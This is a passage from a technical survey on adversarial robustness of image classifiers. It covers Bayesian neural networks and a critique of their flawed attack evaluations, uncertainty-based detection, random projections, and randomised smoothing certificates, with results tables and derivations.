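Bortolussi and colleagues later attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and this time included ordinary networks for comparison. The attack budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST.

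| Data and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% |

These figures are more plausible, because PGD does more damage than FGSM in every row. HMC also does much better than ordinary training on MNIST, with 86% against 33%. However, the attack still averaged the networks' gradients, which is the weaker method.

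The HMC network was also seven points less accurate on unaltered digits than the ordinary one. If a classifier fits the data loosely, its output may change less when its input changes, with or without cancellation between networks. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Blaas and Roberts, which found that narrow priors made networks trained with VI more robust but prevented a good fit. An ordinary network regularised until its clean accuracy fell to 91% would have been a useful control.

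Bortolussi and colleagues also used ZOO, an attack that doesn't need access to gradients because it estimates them from the classifier's outputs at slightly altered inputs. They chose it because it had worked on other networks with vanishing gradients. ZOO did less damage to VI networks than to ordinary ones, and least to HMC networks. But it still relies on estimated gradients, so it can also fail where rounding makes the computed output flat. The training methods are also hard to compare, because the ZOO test used the settings of an experiment in which each method had its own perturbation budget.

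That experiment covered more than 1,000 networks of different sizes and training settings. Among the best ordinary networks, the more accurate ones were less robust to FGSM. The trend reversed for HMC networks, most clearly on MNIST, and wider HMC networks were more robust, as Bortolussi and colleagues expected from the theorem. VI networks behaved more like ordinary ones. The experiment measured robustness by how little FGSM changed the predicted probabilities, so gradient masking could produce the HMC trend if the more accurate HMC networks were also more confident.

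### Faults in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found that the attack averaged gradients instead of targeting the averaged prediction. They also found two numerical problems, both of which involve the softmax function. Softmax turns a network's scores $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. The sampled networks produced very large scores. If the correct score exceeds all the others by more than about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct probability to 1 and the rest to 0, so every component of the gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM does not change the image and PGD never moves from its starting point.

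This may explain the original figures. When Feng and colleagues re-ran the evaluation, the HMC network labelled 95.89% of unaltered digits correctly, almost the same as the 96% and 97% that Carbone and colleagues reported under attack. The original attacks may have left most of the images unchanged.

The code also applied softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, but standard attack software is designed to take scores, so it applies softmax again. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 23% and a probability of 0 into at most about 10%. The attack's loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the correct loss grows without limit as the prediction gets worse.

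Feng and colleagues removed the extra softmax, attacked the averaged prediction and divided the scores by 100 while building the perturbations. They then tested the perturbed digits on the original network, without the rescaling.

| Training | Unaltered digits | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
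| VI | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrected FGSM figure for HMC bears most directly on the theorem, because FGSM uses only the gradient at the image itself, where the theorem predicts that the normal part cancels. The gradient that remained after averaging was enough to reduce accuracy to under 12%. It may still have been very small, because FGSM does not depend on the gradient's size.

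However, the reported and corrected figures are for different budgets. The appendix by Feng and colleagues gives 0.3 for the corrected attack, three times the budget that Carbone and colleagues stated. A budget of 0.3 is standard for MNIST, but it is enough to defeat nearly any network that wasn't adversarially trained. The corrected figures show that these Bayesian networks have almost no robustness at 0.3, but not how robust they are at 0.1, where the ordinary network in the 2024 revision kept 33%. The re-evaluation also doesn't cover that revision's figure of 86% for HMC.

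Other work contained the same kinds of error. In code for a 2021 defence by Zhang and colleagues, the attack targeted one randomly drawn network and used a PGD step size of 10,000, although the perturbation budget was 0.16. Correcting these errors lowered robust accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2%. For their 2021 method, Wicker and colleagues reported 40% for HMC on Fashion-MNIST, but Feng and colleagues put the corrected figure at about 6%.

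The critics dispute only the experiments. They accept the analysis of the infinite limit but argue that it does not seem to account for how real networks behave. Bortolussi and colleagues don't discuss the critique, which appeared in the same year as their revision, and don't seem to have published a reply.

Other researchers had already found Bayesian networks vulnerable. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Däubener, Frank and colleagues note that attackers had succeeded by approximating the gradient with several networks drawn from the posterior. In a 2021 thesis, Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

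### Bayesian and ordinary networks side by side

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. Besides HMC and standard VI, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at each prediction, and function-space VI, which approximates a distribution over functions instead of weights. Their PGD attack took 40 steps, with ten posterior draws at each. The table lists robust accuracy first under FGSM, then under PGD. The networks are small convolutional ones for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18, a larger standard architecture, for CIFAR-10.

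| Training | MNIST, budget 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, budget 0.1 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% / 0.6% | 32.8% / 6.7% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% / 0.5% | 18.5% / 5.4% | 26.5% / 4.2% |
| Standard VI | 2.6% / 0.6% | 14.0% / 5.5% | 37.2% / 5.3% |
| Function-space VI | 41.9% / 0.6% | 23.9% / 5.5% | 43.9% / 5.2% |
| Ordinary | 37.2% / 1.1% | 34.7% / 8.0% | 24.0% / 4.7% |

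Under PGD, the Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary ones, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they did slightly worse. FGSM alone would have made function-space VI look more robust on CIFAR-10, where it kept 44% and ordinary training 24%. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) came out after the critique but still relies on FGSM for its evidence that its Bayesian method is robust on CIFAR-10.

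Every network fails at these budgets, so a test there can't detect a modest advantage. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried smaller budgets, with several priors and training settings. Robust accuracy varied widely with the settings and the random seed, but Bayesian networks had no marked advantage over ordinary ones. This is the best evidence against a partial benefit at budgets such as 0.1. It doesn't rule out such a benefit for large networks with an accurate posterior, since the HMC network had only about 100,000 weights.

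### Uncertainty as a detector

A Bayesian network could also protect its user by rejecting inputs on which the sampled networks disagree. They should disagree when an attacker has pushed an input off the data manifold.

Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that this worked for a dropout network on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in that code too, along with two errors in the comparison between clean, noisy and attacked images. The network normalised each group of images by the group's own statistics, and those statistics could reveal which group an image came from. The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255, so all the noisy images looked nearly alike. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance.

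To test their own networks, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded those the network was most uncertain about in stages, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across all stages. On this measure, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that discards all the clean images first scores 12.5%. Their strongest attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to lower the network's uncertainty.

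Under PGD+, the three less computationally demanding Bayesian methods scored between 17% and 29% on every dataset, so the networks were generally more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Plain PGD, which does not account for uncertainty, also brought all three below 40%. The sampled networks evidently gave many of the same wrong answers, as they would if they shared the weaknesses the attack exploits.

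HMC did better, scoring 60% on MNIST and 41% on Fashion-MNIST under PGD+. The MNIST score is above chance, so a more accurate posterior may preserve some useful uncertainty even when the predicted label is wrong.

An attacker can also target uncertainty directly. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give a general method for pushing any average under the model's predictions towards a chosen target $G^*$. If $\mu(x')$ is that average at the altered input $x'$, the attack minimises $\|\mu(x') - G^*\|^2$, whose gradient is

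$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{x'}\,\mu(x')$$

Both factors are averages that the attacker has to estimate from random draws. Using the same draws for both would bias the product, so the attack uses a separate set for each. A second version of the attack changes the whole predicted distribution instead of one average.

The method was tested on a small network trained on MNIST with variational inference. Without an attack, the network was confident about digits and uncertain about images of letters, so a user could have filtered out the letters. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 nearly eliminated this difference in confidence. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, that budget changes each pixel by less than 2% of the brightness range. Making the network doubt digits was easier than making it confident about letters.

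The same method works for regression. Arce and colleagues attacked a Bayesian network with three hidden neurons that predicted a wine's quality from its chemistry. Altering the reported measurements by at most 0.7 in ℓ2 norm raised the predicted probability that the quality was above 7.5 from almost zero to over 90%. They sampled the network's posterior with a self-tuning form of HMC, so a crude variational approximation did not cause the weakness. But a network this narrow is far from the wide limit in the theorem.

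### Defences that model the attacker

These failures have led some researchers to include attacks in Bayesian training, but it is hard to do this and keep a genuine posterior. Feng and colleagues point out that earlier methods replaced the data with adversarial examples during training, so the result no longer approximated the original model's posterior.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, instead make the attack part of the probability model. They describe the attacker by a distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ over the altered inputs $x'$ that could replace $x$ when the network has weights $\theta$. The posterior then becomes

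$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_i, \theta)}\big[\,p(y_i \mid x', \theta)\,\big]$$

Weights are now probable only if they also correctly label inputs the attacker is likely to produce. Standard adversarial training is the special case with a single worst-case attack and a single setting of the weights.

On MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the accuracy of an undefended VI network fell from 96% to 6% under PGD, which independently confirms that approximate posterior averaging gives little protection. Training with a mixture of random attacks gave 97% accuracy on clean digits and 70% under PGD. Another defence does not change training and instead averages over the clean inputs that an attacker might have started from. Its accuracy was 81% under PGD but only 89% on clean digits, and it needs the whole training set for every prediction.

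The comparison with adversarial training is less informative because the baseline was trained on one-step attacks, whereas adversarial training usually uses PGD. Its robust accuracy under PGD was only 14%, but this rose to 67% when Arce and colleagues added random noise to the one-step training attacks. They used only gradient-based attacks, so some of these figures may be too high.

For linear regression, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) goes further and proves bounds on a model's error on new data under attack. In experiments, its robust posterior consistently withstood attacks better than the standard one. In both papers, the protection comes from including the attacker in the model, not from averaging over the standard posterior.

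### An experiment that would test the theorem

None of these image experiments tests the theorem where its assumptions hold, because nobody knows the exact manifold of digits or photographs. Bortolussi and colleagues came closest in an experiment with data on a line, but they only measured slopes there and did not attack the networks.

A better test would place the data in a known flat subspace through the origin, such as a 10-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional input space. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons would then have about 100,000 weights, few enough for HMC. The results of Hron and colleagues suggest that a layer this wide is enough to approximate the infinite limit.

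A test of a Bayesian network should attack the averaged prediction, using many random starts and checking for vanishing gradients. The result should be checked with a second attack that neither uses nor estimates gradients. Attacking separately along the subspace and perpendicular to it would show which directions the averaging protects. The perturbation size should range from almost zero to the distance between the classes. The controls should include a single draw from the posterior, an equally large ensemble of ordinary networks, and one ordinary network with a weight penalty.

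If the Bayesian average withstood perpendicular attacks up to large budgets while single draws failed, this would mean that cancellation protects a useful region around each input. If it failed at small budgets despite having zero slope at the data, curvature would be the likely cause. If the ordinary ensemble did equally well, Bayesian inference would be unnecessary. The experimenters could then bend the surface, or let the data vary slightly in the perpendicular directions, to see which departure from the theorem's assumptions removes the protection.

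## Adding noise to inputs and projecting them at random

A defender can randomise the input instead of the weights, which avoids having to sample from a posterior. The researchers who proved the averaging theorem also proposed training on random projections of the images. Another defence, randomised smoothing, adds noise to copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. Its guarantee does not depend on the shape of the data.

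### Random projections

*Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi, 2021) builds on Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument that higher codimension gives an attacker more directions to use. If most directions are normal to the data manifold, random directions will be mostly normal too. Carbone et al. therefore expected random projections to pick up the features that matter for attacks.

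The first method, RP-Ensemble, begins with an ordinary trained network. It draws several random matrices with $k$ rows and $n$ columns, whose entries are independent and normal with variance $1/k$. Each matrix projects an image to $k$ numbers, each a random mixture of all the pixels. A separate network learns to classify images from each projection, and the final prediction adds up the probabilities from these networks and the original one. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that these projections change the distances between data points little if $k$ is large enough.

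RP-Regularizer trains a single network. At each training step it projects the images onto a random subspace, maps them back to full size, and penalises the squared length of the loss gradient at the resulting images. A variant computes the gradient at the original images and penalises the length of its random projection.

The table shows accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The DeepFool and C&W attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools their target. The ensemble uses 15 projections for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

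| Data and defence | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 99.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 34.8% | 29.0% |
| MNIST, RP-Ensemble | 97.5% | 64.8% | 60.3% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MNIST, RP-Regularizer | 97.5% | 69.1% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 76.5% | not reported | not reported | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, RP-Ensemble | 63.0% | not reported | not reported | 60.8% | 58.8% |
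| CIFAR-10, RP-Regularizer | 56.5% | not reported | not reported | 55.2% | 54.3% |

Carbone and colleagues computed every perturbation on the undefended network and then tested it on the defended ones. The table therefore measures how well attacks transfer, and gives little evidence of how the defences would hold up against an attacker who knows them. DeepFool and C&W are especially weak in this test because they stop just past the undefended network's decision boundary, and almost any other network has its boundary in a slightly different place. A second undefended network, trained from a different random initialisation, would have been a useful control.

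An adapted attack would be straightforward. The projections are linear and stay fixed after training, so PGD can follow the gradient of the summed probabilities through all of them.

A linear classifier suggests what such an attack would find. Let the classifier score an input as $w \cdot x$, and let the projected version score it as $(Rw)\cdot(Rx)$. The score is unchanged on average, but its gradient is now $R^\top R\,w$. With $M$ independent projections, the typical length of the averaged gradient is

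$$\|w\|\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{n+1}{Mk}}$$

The smallest MNIST projections appear to have had 8 × 8 = 64 numbers. For $n = 784$ and $k = 64$, one projection makes the gradient about 3.6 times as long, so a white-box attacker needs a perturbation only about a quarter as large. The factor falls to 1.35 with 15 projections and to 1 with unlimited projections. Averaging cancels random slopes here, as in the argument for Bayesian networks, but the projections themselves introduced those slopes. Retrained nonlinear networks may behave differently, and the penalty in RP-Regularizer could have a real effect because it shortens gradients directly. Tests with transferred attacks can't show whether either is true.

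### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$. For an input $x$, $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often to copies of $x$ with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every coordinate:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

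Others had already proved weaker guarantees for this procedure when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. Suppose $f$ gives the label A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and gives the next most common label to a share $p_B$. Then $g$ returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

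where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This distance is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, it is 1.16.

The proof bounds how much a shift can reduce the share of noisy copies that $f$ labels A. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, while the region that $f$ labels A stays where it is. Among all regions that contain a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the reduction is largest for a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to $\delta$, with the cloud moving towards that boundary. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart.

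Only the noise along $\delta$ matters for a half-space, and that noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The boundary therefore starts $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from $x$, and the shift brings it $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations closer. So the share of copies with label A is still at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

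By the same reasoning, the share of any other label is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. The two bounds are equal when $\|\delta\| = R$.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. For any longer perturbation, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed version changes its answer.

In practice the defender has to estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$, and accepted a 0.1% chance that the bound was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on $p_A$ stays slightly below 1, so the largest certifiable radius is about $3.8\,\sigma$. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

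Certified accuracy at a radius $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. On ImageNet, it was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound.

The theorem holds for every base classifier and every dataset, whether or not the data lie on a manifold. The certified ball covers on-manifold and off-manifold directions equally. By contrast, the averaging theorem for Bayesian networks requires a flat manifold and controls only the slope at each point.

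### Where the noise goes

The proof does not use the data manifold, but the manifold affects what the base classifier has to do. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, and nearly all directions are normal to the manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of $0.25\sqrt{3072}$, or about 13.9. Assuming an intrinsic dimension of 20, the tangential part of the noise has a typical length of $0.25\sqrt{20}$, or about 1.1. Over 99% of the noise's squared length is therefore normal to the manifold.

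As a result, the base classifier must label images unlike any photograph. Cohen and colleagues note that once $\sigma$ is moderately high, the set of natural images hardly overlaps with the set of their noisy copies, so a network trained only on clean images may fail on the copies. They therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images too. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) makes a similar point about larger images. At a fixed $\sigma$, a high-resolution photograph looks less damaged to a person than a smaller one, but the noise can move it off the manifold in many more directions.

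The noise also has to be much longer than the perturbations it protects against. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is about 0.95, while the noise is 13.9 long. Sutton and colleagues proved that noise as short as the attack would almost never cross a nearby decision boundary. If a flat boundary is 0.5 away, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ crosses it about 2.3% of the time, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure that rate.

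Voting alone does not remove a weakness in a normal direction. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and that its certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. The earlier classifier $x_1 + 10\,x_2$ therefore keeps its steep vertical slope, and its certified radius at $(1,0)$ is only 0.1.

Training on noisy data does reduce that slope. For linear regression, the average squared error on noisy copies of an input is

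$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\big(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)\big)^2\Big] = (y - w \cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

so the noise has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. A weight that doesn't help to fit the data, such as the vertical slope in the example, goes to zero.

Unlike averaging over a posterior, the penalty also suppresses fragile features. In the earlier example of Bayesian regression, the faint coordinate had an average weight of 8.3. Training with input noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ gives it a weight of about 0.016, however many training examples there are. The strong coordinate keeps nearly all of its weight, dropping from 0.5 to 0.47.

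In this linear case, the protection comes from the training, and the vote makes it provable. The formula on the right contains no randomness, so the penalty can also be applied without random draws. Nobody has an equally simple formula for a deep network, so noise is a practical substitute. Like other ways of suppressing faint features, this approach reduces accuracy on clean images.

### Other norms and larger images

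Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball around an input, but attackers often use an ℓ∞ budget. To cover an ℓ∞ ball, the ℓ2 ball must reach its corners, where every coordinate has changed by the full budget. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore the certified ℓ2 radius divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. For a budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 radius must be about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12.2 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates.

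Other noise distributions do not improve on this much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit for any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. The largest radius that such noise can certify in an ℓp norm with $p > 2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^{1/2 - 1/p}$, which is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for ℓ∞.

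The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. If each coordinate has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who adds $\epsilon$ to every coordinate moves the sum by $n\epsilon$, so moving it by one standard deviation takes only $\epsilon = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, this is about 2.3 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Noise spread uniformly over a cube is worse, because the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as $1/n$.

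Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, removed the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. To protect every possible base classifier against a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the noise must have a variance that grows in proportion to $n$ in at least 99% of the pixels. This is because a base classifier could be a test for whether someone has shifted the noise, so the noise must look nearly the same before and after any permitted shift. They conclude that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt{n}$ is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

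This seems to require an impossible amount of noise for large images. With 100,000 samples and a maximum radius of $3.8\,\sigma$, certifying robustness to changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value takes a $\sigma$ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Blum and colleagues warn that in high dimensions the noise will eventually drown out the useful information.

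Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and averaging them removes noise. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 image loses the benefit of its fine detail, but it reduces noise of 3.2 to 0.46 and produces a 32 × 32 image with the same noise level as in the CIFAR-10 case. Certifying an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is therefore no harder for the large image than for the small one, as long as the small one contains enough detail to identify the object.

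Both theorems concern guarantees for every possible base classifier, so a particular smoothed network may be much more robust than its certificate indicates. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that the usual certificate uses information from only one noise distribution, the one used for the vote, and examines what others could add. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, put this into practice by measuring the label probabilities under a second distribution. Under assumptions about the base classifier that they call mild, the certified ℓ2 radius then grows as $\sqrt{n}$, which would offset the factor of $\sqrt{n}$ lost in converting it to ℓ∞.

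### Certificates that use the low dimension of the data

If data occupy only a few dimensions, a defender could discard the other dimensions before adding noise. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project each image onto the leading principal components of the training set. They add Gaussian noise to the resulting coordinates, turn each noisy copy back into an image and take the vote. If $U$ is the matrix whose columns are the components, and smoothing in the small space certifies a radius $R$, the label cannot change for any perturbation in the set

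$$\{\delta : \|U^\top \delta\| \le R\}$$

This set is a cylinder with radius $R$ in the directions that the projection keeps and no limit in the ones it discards, because changes in those directions do not affect the classifier's output. The guarantee holds for any choice of orthonormal directions, so only accuracy depends on the data lying near the subspace.

To show that the discarded directions matter, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on slightly noisy images without projection. They restricted the attack to directions outside the components that hold 99% of the data's variance. When allowed perturbations about four times as large, this attack succeeded about as often as unrestricted PGD. Random noise of the same size was far less effective. The projected classifier is immune to such attacks if it keeps only those components or fewer.

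The volume of a certified region here includes only points inside the cube of possible images. With 450 components on CIFAR-10, the median region had a volume of at least $10^{-3175}$, compared with $10^{-4377}$ for standard smoothing. Clean accuracy was 85.8% with 450 components and 87.8% with standard smoothing. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, 150 components gave $10^{-1578}$, compared with $10^{-4280}$ for standard smoothing.

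Volume is a misleading measure in 3,072 dimensions, where multiplying the radius of an ordinary ball by 2.5 would also give an improvement of 1,202 orders of magnitude. Even that overstates the gain against a white-box attacker, who can stay inside the subspace and leave the cylinder with a perturbation barely longer than $R$. Pfrommer and colleagues found that $R$ was similar to the radius from standard smoothing, so the projection adds little at a fixed ℓ2 budget.

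Projecting to 450 dimensions shortens the noise from about $55\,\sigma$ to $21\,\sigma$ without making the classifier much more certain of its answer, which is surprising if off-manifold noise is what limits smoothing. A likely reason is that a network trained on noisy images has already learned to ignore directions in which the data barely vary, as in the regression example. The subspace also still contains about 430 directions normal to a 20-dimensional manifold.

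A cylinder of unlimited length also has a drawback, because the classifier must ignore any pattern in the discarded directions, even one that a person can see and that changes what the image shows.

Pal and colleagues assume that the data lie close to several low-dimensional flat subspaces, and derive flat-sided certified regions that adapt to those subspaces. In some regimes these regions improve on earlier certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces but proves an ℓ2 radius for the original input, so its result is directly comparable with standard smoothing.

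*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses simple geometry inside a trained network instead of in pixel space. Its method relies on the network's internal representations of images forming roughly bell-shaped clusters. On ImageNet, the method had higher certified accuracy than every method it was compared with except those that use diffusion models, and it ran 9 to 12 times faster than the best diffusion-based method.

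### Discarding unnatural copies

Another way to use geometry would be to discard noisy copies that do not look like valid inputs and take the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then certify a radius that is too large.

The formula's proof uses each label's share of the whole noise cloud, including any copies the defender discards. Suppose the defender discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the rest are labelled A. Putting 0.9 and 0.1 into the formula gives a radius of $1.28\,\sigma$, but only 9% of the cloud was both kept and labelled A. The share of copies kept also changes as the input moves, which the formula doesn't account for.

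In their simplest example, the input is a single number, $\sigma$ is 1, and the classifier gives different labels to negative and positive numbers. The defender keeps only copies below −1 or above 1, where the classifier is over 90% confident. At an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the kept copies get the correct label, which would give a radius of 0.19. The vote changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the supposedly safe radius of a published image classifier that filters copies by confidence.

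The formula stays valid if the set of permitted inputs is convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Natural images do not form a convex set, since the midpoint of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure. For non-convex sets, the defender can use the shares of all copies, including the discarded ones. In the first example these are 0.09 and 0.01, and the radius falls to $0.49\,\sigma$. The defender can sometimes get a larger radius by proving a limit on how widely the kept copies spread, for every input in the region. On an image classifier with a suitable filter, this second certificate covered more images than the first.

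Neither certificate would help a filter that kept only the noisy copies close to the data manifold. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10, the off-manifold part of the noise has a length of about 13.8, which hardly varies from draw to draw. Essentially no copy would land within a distance of 10 of a locally flat manifold, so the defender would have almost no copies to count. Using a fixed denoiser to move the copies back towards the manifold avoids this problem. The denoiser becomes part of the base classifier, so the original theorem applies unchanged.

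### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems do this with a diffusion model as the denoiser. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured how such a system performs on CIFAR-10 at different noise levels and compared it with their own method, which chooses a noise level for each image. The columns after the first give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Method | Unaltered images | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
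|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Noise level chosen per image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The zeros occur because a finite sample can certify only a limited radius, about $3.2\,\sigma$ for the 10,000 copies used here. More noise increases this radius but makes the classifier less accurate near the image.

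Choosing the noise level for each image is risky, because an attacker could alter the image to change the choice. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds within any region where the chosen level stays the same. They pick the level with a second smoothed classifier, whose certified radius guarantees that the level stays the same within it. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the main classifier's. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

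*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports higher figures on CIFAR-10, with 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0. The 12.5% figure is for $\sigma = 0.5$, where ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 1.9, so it must depend on more samples or a different certificate. On ImageNet the same method reached 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, slightly below the 34.8% that Sun and colleagues measured for a denoiser with fixed noise. That denoiser also certified 64.4% at 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, compared with the 2019 figures of 49% and 37%.

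*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with a local linear approximation of the network.

These guarantees remain far below the robustness that attacks suggest is possible. A radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the best certified accuracy in the table at that radius is 8.8%. The best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of about 75% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Since the two figures also come from different networks, they don't show that smoothed networks are less robust, only that much of the apparent robustness can't yet be proved by smoothing.

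The main alternative to adding noise for proving robustness in the ℓ2 norm is to build the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, which limits how fast its score $f(x)$ can change. If the score changes by at most $K$ times the distance the input moves, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least $|f(x)|/K$ to change the label. Smoothing implies a similar limit, since $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's share of the vote changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

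Such networks used to be small and inaccurate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to between one and two billion weights and found that they kept improving with size. They built the layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and from operations that shift parts of the image sideways. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, their certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this type. The guarantee has no sampling error and does not require thousands of noisy copies of each image.

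## Returning inputs to the data manifold with diffusion models

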